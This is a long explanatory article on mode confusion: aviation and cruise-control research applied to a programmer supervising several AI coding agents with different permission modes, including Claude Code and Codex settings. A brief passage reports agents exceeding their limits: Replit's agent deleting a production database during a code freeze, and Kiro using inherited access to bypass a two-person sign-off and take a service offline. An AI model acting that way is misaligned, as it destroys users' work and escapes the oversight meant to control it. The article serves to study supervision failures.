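# Mode Confusion When One Person Supervises AI Agents with Different Autonomy Defaults

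## What mode confusion is, and how having several agents adds to it

Mode confusion is a false or missing belief about which state a machine is in, or about what it does in that state. Researchers first described its effects in text editors and later, at much greater length, in airline cockpits, where it probably contributed to fatal crashes. It can also affect anyone who supervises AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. One person often supervises several agents, and these may differ in their autonomy defaults, meaning what each agent is allowed to do without asking when nobody has changed its settings. A supervisor who is wrong about how much an agent is currently allowed to do on its own may give it an instruction that does damage, or may fail to stop it when it needs stopping.

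### The basic terms, shown on a cruise control

Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, describe an incident from Degani's own driving. On a rainy night, in slow traffic, he set his car's cruise control to 40 miles per hour. When the rain stopped and the traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By then he had forgotten about the cruise control, and the car had no indicator to remind him. His exit ramp ran downhill, then up to a curve and a busy intersection, so he took his foot off the pedal to coast. When the car slowed to just under 40, the cruise control jolted it forward, and Degani lost control as it sped into the intersection, which was luckily empty.

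A mode is a state of a system that determines how it responds to an input or event. In a car with cruise control, for example, the effect of lifting a foot from the accelerator depends on the mode. If the driver has turned the cruise control on but stored no speed, the car keeps slowing down. If the driver has stored a speed and is overriding it with the accelerator, the car slows to the stored speed and holds it.

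A mode error is an action or omission that would be right in the mode the person believes is active but is wrong in the actual one. Coasting down the ramp was a mode error because it would have been sensible with no speed stored but was dangerous with 40 stored. The mode confusion behind it was Degani's belief that only his foot controlled the speed. Mode awareness is knowing which mode a system is in, what that mode does and which mode will come next. The last part is easy to overlook, but Degani needed to know, while driving at 60, what the car would do at 40.

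A person can be confused for a long time before anything looks wrong. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) illustrates this with a small abstract machine and a user's mental model of how it behaves. Given the inputs a, a, a, a, the machine produces the outputs x, y, z, x, as the user expects. Given a, b, a, a, it produces x, y, z, z, but the user still expects x, y, z, x. The user's model lacks one of the machine's modes, so it diverges from the machine after the second input, but the outputs match the user's expectations until the fourth.

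Bredereke and Lankenau found that most earlier work did not define mode confusion precisely, and they proposed an exact definition. In it, P is the machine's behaviour as the user perceives it, and E is the behaviour the user expects, both limited to what matters for safety. Each is a set of pairs (s, X), where s is a possible sequence of events and X is a set of events that the machine may refuse to perform afterwards. Mode confusion occurs if P allows an event sequence that E rules out, or if P contains a pair that is not in E. This means the machine can do something the user has ruled out or fail to do something the user counts on.

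On this definition, a user who knows that she doesn't know whether a machine will stop and ask is not confused, because her E is larger and covers both possibilities. She can check. A missing belief causes harm when the person hasn't noticed that it's missing and relies on habit instead.

### From text editors to machines that act by themselves

The idea comes from the psychologist Donald Norman's work on slips, which are actions that people perform without intending to. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) reviewed roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection, and classed some as mode errors. The name came from text editors, which had separate modes for entering text and giving commands. In one experimental editor, a person who tried to insert the word "edit" while it was in command mode would destroy the whole manuscript and then the means of undoing the damage.

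Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, saw a problem with classing a mode error as a slip. On the surface, the user's action matches her intention, but she has lost track of the machine's state, which determines what the action means. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Norman also placed the fault in how the person had classified the situation and considered the rest of the act properly done. The objection still matters in practice, because advice to type more carefully doesn't help someone who typed exactly what she meant to. Woods and colleagues also stress that a mode error requires both a user who loses track of the mode and a machine that gives the same input different meanings, so it makes little sense to blame the user alone.

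Norman's editor acted only when its user gave a command, so being in the wrong mode led to errors of commission, in which the person gives the wrong command. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argued that this classic concept of mode error was inadequate for cockpit automation. A flight management system, the computer that steers an aircraft along a programmed path, can carry out long sequences of tasks, including the landing, without further commands. If it is in the wrong mode, the situation can get worse while the pilots do nothing. Pilots can therefore also make errors of omission, in which they fail to intervene. These are harder to catch because a wrong setting may have no visible effect for a long time.

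Two crashes of Airbus A320 airliners show the difference. Near Strasbourg in 1992, the crew appears to have entered "33", intending a 3.3-degree descent angle. The automation was in a mode that treated "33" as 3,300 feet per minute, about three times the descent rate the crew wanted, and 87 people died. Woods and colleagues interpret this as at least partly a mode error of the old kind, in which a person gives a wrong command.

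By Sarter and Woods's account, the crew in the 1990 Bangalore crash unknowingly put the automation into a mode called open descent, in which the engines go to idle and the automation disregards any altitude limits in its program. The pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had entered earlier, and within that range, selecting a lower altitude also activated open descent. He probably expected no change of mode and so didn't look for one. The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle. Woods and colleagues count at least five ways of getting into open descent, three of which involve no explicit selection of it. The researchers hedge their accounts of what the pilots believed in both crashes because those accounts are reconstructions, but the design of the automation did allow both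 errors.

The change at Bangalore was an uncommanded mode change, meaning one that the person did not directly order. The cruise control also made one when the car's speed fell to 40.

### Faulty mental models and opaque displays

Sarter and Woods, drawing partly on their experiments with airline pilots, trace failures of mode awareness to two sources. One is a "buggy" mental model, meaning that the person doesn't know what a mode does or how one mode leads to another. The other is an opaque display, which may contain all the information, but as scattered labels and numbers that the person has to interpret to work out what the machine is doing and what it will do next. They hold designers responsible for both, for giving people more to know and track without helping them learn it or making it easy to see.

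Better training cannot fix the whole problem, as Andre and Degani's analysis of the cruise control shows. The switches sit in the same position whether the driver has only turned the system on or has stored a speed and is overriding it. Even a driver who fully understood the system could not tell from the controls whether the car would coast or the cruise control would take over. The driver had to remember, and Andre and Degani hold that a person should never have to rely on memory for this. Clear labels are not enough either, because a label reading "open descent" is of little use to a pilot who doesn't know what open descent does to the engines.

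Later work divides the causes further. Bredereke and Lankenau distinguish four: wrong knowledge of the machine, wrong simplification of that knowledge under pressure, a missed or mistaken observation, and a failure to keep the mental model up to date. The first two belong with faulty mental models, and the third belongs mostly with opaque displays. The fourth fits neither heading neatly, though a good display makes it far less harmful because the person can check the mode instead of remembering it. A NASA paper, *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, treats difficulty in prediction as a separate cause from misidentifying the current mode and misunderstanding how it behaves. That seems a sensible addition for machines that change mode by themselves.

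### Three agents under one supervisor

Suppose a programmer supervises three coding agents on one project. Agent A asks before every edit. Agent B edits freely inside a sandbox, a technical boundary on the files, programs and networks it can reach, and asks only when it needs to leave. Agent C sends its approval requests to a reviewing model, a second AI system that allows or refuses them in the programmer's place.

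After a morning with agent A, the programmer is used to giving rough instructions and settling the details when each edit comes up for approval. She tells agent B to clear out the old test data, expecting to see every deletion first. B deletes a folder she wanted to keep, while staying inside its sandbox and within its permissions. Her instruction was a wrong command for B, though it would have been safe with A.

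Meanwhile, agent C has been quiet for twenty minutes. When A is quiet, no file has changed, because A can't change one without her approval. She assumes the same is true of C and leaves it alone. But the reviewing model has been approving C's requests, and C is well into rewriting a part of the program that she would have told it not to touch. The opposite mistake usually does less harm. If she assumes that A gets its approvals elsewhere, as C does, A sits waiting and she loses some time.

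With a single agent, the programmer could make either error only by losing track of that agent's mode. For example, she might have allowed B to edit freely last week and forgotten. With several agents, she can also treat one as if it were another. This is negative transfer, which means applying a habit learned with one system to another where it is wrong. It can happen even if she knows how B works. She might well explain it correctly when asked, and an hour later still talk to B as though it were A.

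Norman's collection contains cases of this sort, although he classified them as mode errors. People typed the symbol that one text editor required at the end of a text into other systems that had no use for it. Someone tried to push the carriage by hand on a typewriter that had no movable carriage. He also described "capture" errors, in which a familiar routine displaces the one a person intended: "Pass too near a well-formed habit and it will capture your behavior." A supervisor is very near such a habit when B looks and writes like A, the agent she has used all morning. A mode indicator may therefore help a supervisor who is acting on a habit from A less than one who has lost track of B, because she has no doubt that would make her look at it.

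Shared controls probably make this worse. Andre and Degani also discuss a universal remote that operates a television, a stereo, a video recorder and a cable box. If a viewer starts a tape and then presses "mute" when the phone rings, nothing happens, because the remote is still set to the video recorder and muting is a television command. Nothing on the remote shows which machine it is set to control. A supervisor who types to three agents in turn through a single window can easily make a similar mistake, but an agent, unlike the video recorder, will often carry out an instruction meant for another.

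A supervisor who forgets nothing can still lose track of an agent's mode, because the mode may change while she is looking elsewhere. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) describes a "watch mode" in OpenAI's Operator and ChatGPT agent. On sites with sensitive information, such as email or financial services, these agents stop taking their regular screenshots and require the user's direct supervision. The agent's progress through its task triggers the change, much as the aircraft's progress through its descent did at Bangalore. Watch mode makes the agent more cautious, so missing the change is unlikely to be disastrous. Missing an uncommanded change towards more freedom would be riskier. Other people can also change an agent's mode. Sarter and Woods noted that a system is harder to track when several users can operate it without one another's consent,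 and the programmer faces this problem if a colleague loosens agent B's settings.

If A, B and C all had the same default, the programmer would have to learn one set of rules and track three current states. With different defaults, she still has three states to track, but she has to learn three sets of rules and may apply one agent's rules to another. In this one respect, five agents of the same kind may well be easier to supervise than three of different kinds.

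That argument rests on how the errors work, though, and no measurements support it yet. No experiment seems to have varied autonomy defaults across AI agents under one supervisor. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, point out that the older research on sparse human supervision concerned trained operators of fixed-function automation, whereas people now delegate open-ended tasks to agents in ordinary language. It is hard to say whether this makes mode confusion a bigger or smaller problem. Someone who started using an agent last month presumably has a worse mental model of it than a pilot has of an autopilot, but a supervisor of coding agents often has minutes or hours to notice a mistake, and can undo many of them.

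Wang and colleagues' own evidence comes from 695 documented incidents with AI agents. They conclude that the same model can fail differently on the same task under different configurations, because what a person can do about a failure depends on how much the agent completes before the person is next involved. This supports the view that an agent's configuration matters, and therefore that false beliefs about it matter, but it doesn't show how often people hold such beliefs. Incident reports rarely record approval requirements consistently, so Wang and colleagues could sort the cases only into low and high autonomy.

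### Problems that resemble mode confusion

Several other problems between supervisors and agents can look like mode confusion to an observer. Overtrust means relying on an agent more than its work deserves, and it can happen even when the supervisor knows exactly what the agent may do without asking. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes people who trust AI decisions when the evidence contradicts them. In approval fatigue, the supervisor knows that an agent is asking for permission but has had so many requests that she no longer reads them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns designers about this as "consent fatigue". In a misunderstanding of the task, the supervisor is right about what the agent may do alone, but the two differ over what it is supposed to achieve. An agent exceeds its limits when the supervisor is right about what it may do and it does something else anyway, as when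 Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's production database during a code freeze in July 2025.

Real incidents can be hard to classify. Wang and colleagues also describe how Amazon's Kiro agent, while fixing a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the two-person sign-off for production changes and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for roughly thirteen hours. If the engineer knew about the inherited access, this was a case of an agent exceeding its limits. If not, the engineer was also wrong about what the agent could do without asking, and the incident was partly mode confusion.

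## Recognising the errors: what studies of airline pilots found

Cases like Kiro's are hard to classify partly because nobody recorded what the supervisor believed at the time. Researchers who study airline pilots can avoid this problem by putting a pilot in a simulator, setting up a situation in which a false belief about the mode would matter, and asking the pilot what the aircraft will do next. Sarter and Woods did this in the early 1990s, guided by two preparatory studies. All three studies concerned the Boeing 737-300, an airliner with a flight management system.

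### What surprised pilots in ordinary service

Sarter and Woods first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. Two-thirds of them agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes or features they didn't understand. Pilots who had been surprised were presumably more likely to reply, so the figures may be too high for the airline as a whole.

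The incidents the pilots described are more informative than the ratings. Many concerned vertical navigation, in which the computer plans and flies climbs and descents. In one case, air traffic control had told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew had not changed the figure in the computer. The aircraft did not begin its descent at the point shown on the display. By the time the crew worked out why, their speed had fallen from 280 knots to 190, and the computer then descended at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its path. Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. For example, a pilot might select a fixed rate of climb and find that the automation had switched to another mode because the climb was too steep to keep the airspeed in range.

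A further 54 reports are more directly relevant to supervising several agents. During the survey, three slightly different versions of the flight management software were in use, which required different formats and procedures for entering some data. The computer rejected pilots' entries, often when they were short of time, and the message "Invalid Entry" didn't help them find the right format. In some cases this contributed to aircraft breaking altitude restrictions. These pilots were moving between machines that looked alike but followed different rules, as the programmer does when she turns from agent A to agent B. The comparison is only partial because each pilot used one machine at a time and the machine rejected the wrong input, whereas an agent will more often accept an instruction and carry it out under its own rules.

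In the second study, Sarter and Woods watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300. The crews picked up the standard procedures quickly, but even late in training they had trouble understanding how the parts of the system worked together. Pilots could often describe what the autothrottle, which sets engine thrust, does during a normal takeoff, but struggled to say what that meant for an aborted one. Psychologists call this inert knowledge, which a person can recite but doesn't use when the situation calls for it.

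### The experiment with 20 pilots

Twenty airline pilots then each flew a simulated flight of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in service and averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on it. An instructor sat beside the pilot and played both the co-pilot and air traffic control, while an observer sat behind, took notes and introduced faults. Some tests were events during the flight, and others were questions, mostly asked in quiet periods, about situations there wasn't time to simulate.

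Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. On seven other tasks, more than 14 showed gaps. Most of these tasks involved an unusual situation or required pilots to predict what the automation would do next.

Just before takeoff, the instructor asked the pilots how they would abort at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle on this aircraft drives the throttles towards takeoff thrust. If the pilot pulls the throttles back without disconnecting the autothrottle, they move forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots said they would pull the throttles back, use reverse thrust and brake, but didn't mention the autothrottle.

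Sarter and Woods counted 13 pilots (65%) who did not realise that the autothrottle controlled the thrust. Another three knew how it worked but hadn't applied that knowledge. They were apparently the three who saw that they had missed a step when asked directly whether they would disconnect it. Only four pilots gave the right answer at once, and one of them thought disconnecting the autothrottle was just standard procedure and didn't know what would happen otherwise.

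The three pilots who knew this but didn't apply it are the experiment's clearest case of inert knowledge. They resemble the programmer who can explain agent B's permissions when asked but still talks to B as though it were A. Far more pilots, however, had a gap in their knowledge. The pilots were also only describing the procedure, and some might have felt the throttles move and reacted in time if they had been carrying it out.

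In approach mode, the aircraft follows two radio signals down to the runway, one for direction and one, the glideslope, for the angle of descent. The pilots had to say how they would leave this mode if air traffic control suddenly told them to change heading and altitude. Three pilots knew all three ways to do it, three knew two, and seven knew none. The remaining seven gave at least one method that works and at least one that doesn't, such as pressing the approach button again. Sarter and Woods say elsewhere that 14 pilots "knew" at least one inappropriate method, which presumably includes the seven who knew no working one.

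One crew in the survey had this problem on a real flight. Late in an approach, air traffic control asked them to hold their altitude and turn left by 90 degrees. They tried altitude hold and heading select, but neither replaced the approach mode, and in the end they turned off all the automation.

A go-around is an abandoned landing, in which the aircraft climbs away for another attempt. The automation makes go-around mode available once the aircraft descends below 2,000 feet with the autothrottle armed. Pilots must know when to expect the go-around indication to notice that it is late, but only five of the 20 did. Eight knew that it depended on altitude but not which altitude, four had no idea, and three thought it came when the aircraft picked up the glideslope.

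Experienced pilots can fail to notice when a symbol disappears from a display. At about 3,000 feet, the simulator cut off the glideslope signal, and the glideslope indicator and guidance bars vanished from the display the pilots were looking at. Some took several minutes to realise that anything was wrong, though nobody timed them precisely. Sarter and Woods concluded that removing a symbol may be a poor way to indicate a fault.

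**Entering a target without activating a mode.** This aircraft doesn't follow a newly entered altitude or route until the pilot activates a suitable mode, often with a button on a different panel. Pilots left out this step 11 times and were surprised when the aircraft didn't respond. In seven cases they activated no mode at all. In the other four, they began the manoeuvre in a simpler mode, entered the new data and forgot to switch modes.

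Sarter and Woods suggest that the pilots treated the automation like a human colleague, who would understand a new altitude as an instruction to fly to it. This habit seems even more likely with AI agents, because people instruct them in ordinary language.

Experience reduced some of these errors but not others. The six trainees were responsible for nine of the 11 failures to activate a mode. But 16 pilots omitted the autothrottle step in the aborted takeoff, so at least ten of the 14 experienced pilots must have done so. After the flight, one participant commented, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods explain that pilots can work for a long time using the few modes they know well, and rarely meet a situation that exposes the gaps in their knowledge.

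These results are better evidence of which errors occur, and of how well routine competence can hide them, than of how often pilots make them in ordinary flying. Sarter and Woods chose the situations because pilots had already reported trouble with them, and the participants were 20 volunteers on a single type of aircraft.

### Two accidents and the time the crews had

When the crew in the 1992 Strasbourg accident set up their 3.3-degree descent, they probably believed that the automation was in flight path angle mode, but it was almost certainly in vertical speed mode. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) describes the cues that could have alerted them to the error. The selection window showed "33" instead of "3.3", and the letters naming the mode were about a third the size of the numbers. The main flight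 display also showed the active mode. About 40 seconds before impact, the vertical speed indicator should have turned amber.

By the report's clock times, the crew had 58 seconds between the start of the descent and the impact. The FAA's summary, *Airbus A320-111*, gives about 45. With 28 seconds left, the captain noticed the aircraft was going too fast and extended the airbrakes, apparently without asking why it was speeding up. Twelve seconds later he said they would have to watch that it didn't descend. The Commission of Investigation concluded that he still didn't know the rate of descent, because otherwise he would have reacted at once.

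It is not certain that this was mode confusion. The Commission of Investigation's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993) calls a misunderstanding about the mode "quite probable", but also suggests that the captain may have meant to use vertical speed mode and dialled in 3.3 from habit, having just worked out that figure for the approach briefing. In that case, the captain would have entered the wrong number without being mistaken about the mode. The commission thought a fault in the control panel very improbable.

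In each of these versions, the crew also failed to notice that the aircraft was descending about four times as fast as it should have been. The commission attributed this to poor cross-checking between the pilots, very little communication, a late change of plan and a sudden rise in workload, which left both concentrating on lining up with the runway. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system. Both pilots were new to the A320, with 162 and 61 hours on it.

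In 2013, the crew of Asiana Airlines flight 214 made the reverse of the error in the aborted takeoff. The pilots in the simulator forgot that the autothrottle was controlling the thrust, whereas the pilot flying the Asiana Boeing 777 was relying on the autothrottle to control the airspeed when it wasn't doing so.

*Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, a summary by the US accident investigation agency, the NTSB, describes how the pilot, too high on the approach to San Francisco, selected a mode that he expected to bring the aircraft down faster. Because the aircraft was below the altitude set in the automation, it began to climb instead. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle, which switched the autothrottle to a mode called HOLD, in which it doesn't control airspeed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. The aircraft hit a seawall short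 of the runway, and three passengers died.

The crew could have discovered the problem from the mode indication, the falling airspeed or the throttles, which stayed at idle. According to Plane & Pilot's *Asiana Flight 214*, the pilot chose the mode at 1,600 feet, just before the switch to HOLD. At 1,200 feet per minute, the descent rate the NTSB gives for a later point in the approach, the crew would have had roughly 80 seconds before reaching the ground. At about 200 feet, they realised they were slow and low. They started a go-around below 100 feet, too late for the aircraft to complete it.

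According to UPI's *NTSB* (2013), a news report on the investigation, the pilot said he believed the autothrottle was "always working", even in HOLD. Two pilots from his training class said an instructor had specifically told them that the autothrottle would not re-engage by itself from HOLD. The statements don't establish whether he had learned this but failed to use it, which would make it inert knowledge, or had never taken it in, which would make it a gap in his knowledge.

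He also had some reason to expect protection against low speed. Informa Markets, a trade publisher, describes a simulator session in which the captain saw a fully disconnected autothrottle "wake up" and add thrust when the aircraft got too slow. An autothrottle that is connected but in HOLD doesn't do this. FlightGlobal reports that a test pilot for the US regulator, flying a Boeing 787 with a similar autothrottle, told investigators that he didn't understand the feature either.

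The NTSB found that the mode change was one of several causes. It gave the probable cause as the mismanaged descent, the unintended loss of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and the late go-around. Contributing factors included complex automation that Boeing's documents and Asiana's training described inadequately, non-standard communication, weak training in visual approaches, inadequate supervision by the instructor pilot and fatigue.

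In both accidents, the crew reacted to what the aircraft was doing and not to the mode display. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) found that crews generally discover a false belief this way, when the aircraft does something they didn't expect. By then there may be little time to recover. At Strasbourg, the captain did notice something odd but corrected the symptom. A supervisor could easily do the same by repairing an agent's unwanted edit without asking why the agent was able to make it.

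However, most mode errors end harmlessly. According to Woods and Sarter, this is because skilled crews usually catch the problem and because a disaster generally requires several other things to go wrong at once.

### Whether pilots still have the problem

The problem persisted beyond the cockpits of the early 1990s. Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, cites Boeing research in which pilots failed to detect 30–40% of mode changes, even though a green box on the main display highlighted each one. He also describes a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers induced uncommanded changes of vertical mode. Eleven of 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended flight path, although the display showed each change as usual.

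Reports from ordinary flights fit these results. In December 2007, turbulence from another aircraft switched a Boeing 737-700's automation out of the mode that was turning the plane to a selected heading. Neither pilot noticed until air traffic control corrected them, when they were about 70 degrees off course. In another report, a DC-9 first officer cleaning the controls with a wet wipe knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold and into a climb.

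More recent evidence is thinner. In *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, Barshi (2024), a NASA researcher and qualified airline pilot, writes that surprises of this kind continue "all the way to the very present". He cites a 2024 paper by Dekker and Woods on automation that is "strong, silent, and wrong". His article offers expert judgement but no new measurements. It supports the view that the problem persists, but it is hard to tell from it whether pilots now make these errors less often than in 1993 or 2013.

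### What the same errors might look like among AI agents

The table below gives a sign of each error in the cockpit and the sign the programmer might see with agent A (which asks before every edit), B (which edits freely in its sandbox) or C (which answers to a reviewing model). The signs in the right-hand column are inferred from the cockpit evidence and have not been observed in people supervising agents.

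| Error | Sign in the cockpit | Possible sign among agents A, B and C (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a command that means something different in the actual mode | The aircraft descends about four times as fast as intended | B deletes a folder at once, when the programmer expected a request first |
| Believing that the automation is taking care of something when it isn't | Airspeed keeps falling while the throttles stay at idle | B's edits pile up unchecked, because the programmer thinks that C's reviewing model covers B too |
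| Believing that one has taken control when the automation still has it | The throttles come forward again after the pilot pulls them back | The programmer reverses one of B's edits by hand, and B makes it again |
| Giving an instruction without the step that starts the work | The aircraft stays at its old altitude after the pilot enters a new one | A makes no progress, because it is waiting for an approval that the programmer doesn't know it needs |
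| Missing an uncommanded change of mode | The aircraft turns past its assigned heading | A's requests stop but its edits continue, because a colleague has changed its settings |
| Trying to leave a mode by a method that doesn't work | The pilot presses the approach button again, and the aircraft stays on the approach | The programmer tells B to be careful, and its next edit still arrives without a request |
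| Applying one system's rules to another | The computer rejects an entry in a format that another version accepts | The programmer looks for C's requests where A's appear, and takes their absence to mean that C is idle |

Several of the signs in the right-hand column are absences, such as a request that never comes. The pilots who lost the glideslope were slow to notice, which suggests that people will be slow to notice these signs too.

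The comparison with aircraft is weakest where it assumes that a mode fixes behaviour. A typical airliner has about 25 modes, according to a figure Rosenkrans cites, but engineers define each one, and a pilot who knows the mode and the flight conditions can in principle work out what the aircraft will do. An agent's behaviour can vary within a mode. Agent B might stop to ask about one deletion, although its permissions don't require it to, and then carry out the next ten without asking. The programmer could reasonably conclude from the first that B always asks before deleting. This variation also makes a surprise weaker evidence of mode confusion than it would be in a cockpit, because the programmer may be right about B's mode and still be surprised by what B does within it.

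Agents' settings can also change with a software update. Aircraft software changes too, as the 54 reports of rejected entries show, but airlines train crews on each type of aircraft, and the crews fly it for years. The Commission of Investigation cites research suggesting that pilots need about 800 flying hours to form a clear idea of what they do and don't know about a new-generation aircraft. If supervisors need a similar amount of time with an agent, frequent updates could keep them at the stage the Strasbourg crew had reached, able to operate the system but not yet aware of what they have misunderstood about it. Supervisors may also lack a second person to catch their mistakes. Airlines assign at least two trained pilots to one set of automation and expect them to check each other, whereas the programmer is watching three agents alone.

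## Working out what each agent will do without asking

Unlike an airline pilot, the programmer has no formal training on agents A, B and C, so she has to find out for herself what each will do without asking. She needs to know each agent's effective permissions, meaning what it can do without asking, given its mode, its rules, its sandbox and any settings her organisation imposes. These permissions can differ a great deal from what the mode's name suggests.

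For each agent, she should be able to answer seven questions:

1. Which mode does a session start in, and what decides that?
2. Which rules override the mode, and who can set them?
3. Which files, programs and networks does the sandbox let the agent reach?
4. Who answers the agent's requests: the programmer, a reviewing model or nobody?
5. If the agent starts subagents (further agents that do part of its task), which permissions do they inherit?
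6. Does the agent present a plan before acting, and what does approving the plan allow?
7. After a refusal or a failure, does the agent stop, try another way or carry on?

A supervisor can find most of these answers in the documentation and the rest through a short trial. Each answer needs a date, because product makers changed several of them during 2026.

### How Claude Code chooses a starting mode

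Claude Code is a coding agent made by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, as it stood on 23 September 2026, it has six modes:

- In Manual mode, it reads files freely but asks before most edits, shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and uses of the network.
- In accept-edits mode, it also edits, moves, copies and deletes files in the project folder without asking.
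- In plan mode, it researches and proposes changes, and normally can't make them until the user approves the plan.
- In auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews actions in the user's place.
- In don't-ask mode, it refuses anything that would otherwise need approval.
- In bypass mode, it does almost everything without a prompt or a check.

In settings files, Manual mode is named `default`. The name made sense when sessions started in Manual unless the user chose otherwise. But on 14 August 2026, auto became the starting mode for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) had announced. A programmer on those plans now gets auto mode by leaving the setting blank and Manual by setting it to `default`.

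In a terminal, Claude Code starts in the mode set by an option typed at launch. Without that option, it uses the mode in a settings file, or a built-in default if the file doesn't set one. The built-in default is Manual on Enterprise plans and auto on Pro. Even on Pro, a session starts in Manual if a settings file turns auto mode off, a script launches the session non-interactively, or the model comes through a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock.

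The first Claude Code session after an upgrade to a version that adds the new default also starts in Manual. The programmer could therefore see Manual after upgrading, conclude that nothing had changed and find her next session in auto. In a terminal, Claude Code displays a notice of the new starting mode only once, at the top of the first session it affects.

The starting mode also depends on the interface. If the project's settings file specifies plan mode, a terminal session will start in plan mode, but the extension for VS Code, a popular code editor, ignores the project's settings and may reuse the mode the programmer last picked there. The web version has no Manual option because its cloud sessions approve file edits in advance in every mode. The programmer could open the same project in three places and get three different starting modes.

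These details may already have changed for some users. On 22 October, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week, and that Enterprise administrators would get an email before their default changed.

### How the mode can change during a session

If a session should start in auto mode but can't, Claude Code starts it in Manual. An administrator may have turned auto mode off, the chosen model may not support it, or Anthropic may have temporarily disabled it on its servers. In Classmethod's *Trying auto mode with Claude Code via Amazon Bedrock*, a developer found that the option appeared with some models but not others. Falling back to Manual is the cautious choice, but a programmer who leaves the agent running overnight may find in the morning that it stopped at its first permission request.

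Auto mode also pauses if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total. Claude Code then goes back to asking the user. Approving the action in the prompt also resumes auto mode, so the classifier returns to judging the actions that follow.

Other prompts change the mode openly. Since version 2.1.247, a request to run a shell command in Manual or accept-edits mode can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode". Approving a plan also sets the mode for the work that follows. The first option normally approves the plan and uses auto mode. If auto mode is unavailable, the first option accepts edits automatically instead. If the user launched the session with bypass mode enabled, the first option switches to bypass.

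The pilot at Bangalore faced a similar design, in which selecting a lower altitude could also put the aircraft into open descent. Claude Code's options include the change of mode in their text, so a user who reads them will know about it. But someone answering her thirtieth prompt of the morning may pick an option by its position in the list without reading it.

Typing an instruction doesn't change the mode. But in auto mode, the classifier blocks actions that contradict a limit the programmer has stated, such as "don't push". It finds the limit by rereading the conversation, so the limit can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a written rule for anything that must never happen.

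### Rules and sandboxes that override the mode

Claude Code checks three kinds of rule along with the mode. A deny rule blocks an action in every mode, including bypass. An ask rule forces a prompt, except in don't-ask mode, where Claude Code refuses the action. An allow rule approves an action in advance, so with a broad one, Claude Code may prompt for few actions even in Manual mode.

Such rules are common. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had created an allow rule for shell commands. Many of these rules covered every command starting with a particular word, such as `python`, which in practice allows nearly anything. A programmer with that rule may see "manual mode on" in the status bar while Claude runs Python programs without asking.

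Auto mode suspends allow rules this broad and sends the commands to the classifier, then restores the rules when the user leaves the mode. If this programmer switched from Manual to auto, the classifier would check some commands that previously ran unchecked.

Claude Code's sandbox can also reduce prompts in Manual mode. Its "auto-allow" setting lets shell commands run without approval as long as they stay inside the sandbox. In Plan mode, if the user launched the session with bypass mode available, Claude is still instructed to plan without editing, but Claude Code no longer blocks edits that Claude attempts.

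### Codex separates what is possible from when to ask

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses three settings for what Claude Code mostly combines in one mode. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, as of May 2026, describes them:

- The sandbox mode determines what Codex can technically do. It can be `read-only`, `workspace-write` (which allows edits in the project folder) or `danger-full-access`.
- The approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. The main choices now are `on-request`, which means asking before going beyond the sandbox, and `never`.
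- The reviewer, either the user or a second agent, answers the requests.

This makes it easier to see why an agent did or didn't ask, but you can't predict what it will do from any single setting. With the policy `never`, a Codex agent in a read-only sandbox can only read files, while one with full access can do almost anything on the computer. The effect of `on-request` also depends on the sandbox. In full-access mode, Codex has few occasions to ask because there is no boundary to cross.

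Codex also adjusts its starting settings to the folder. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of May 2026, Codex recommends `workspace-write` with `on-request` for version-controlled folders and `read-only` for others. It may also start in `read-only` until the user marks a folder as trusted.

The newest description of the starting settings is OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page, as it stood on 3 September 2026. The recommended mode appears in the menu as "Ask for approval". In this mode, Codex edits files in the project and runs routine commands without asking, and stops only before using the internet or leaving the project. A programmer who has spent the morning with agent A could easily expect a mode with that name to behave like A, but it behaves like B.

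In April 2026, OpenAI added a way to hand the remaining requests to a reviewing agent. Codex doesn't consult this agent about anything the sandbox already allows. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, present this option as an alternative to both frequent approvals and full access. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays the same. But the programmer no longer sees most of the requests, so the agent will seem to her to have become freer.

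Older settings can override newer ones. As of July 2026, OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles that define an agent's access to files and networks. If any loaded settings file still contains the older `sandbox_mode`, Codex normally uses the older settings instead of the profile. Someone who reads only the profile would then list the wrong permissions.

### How other agents report their modes

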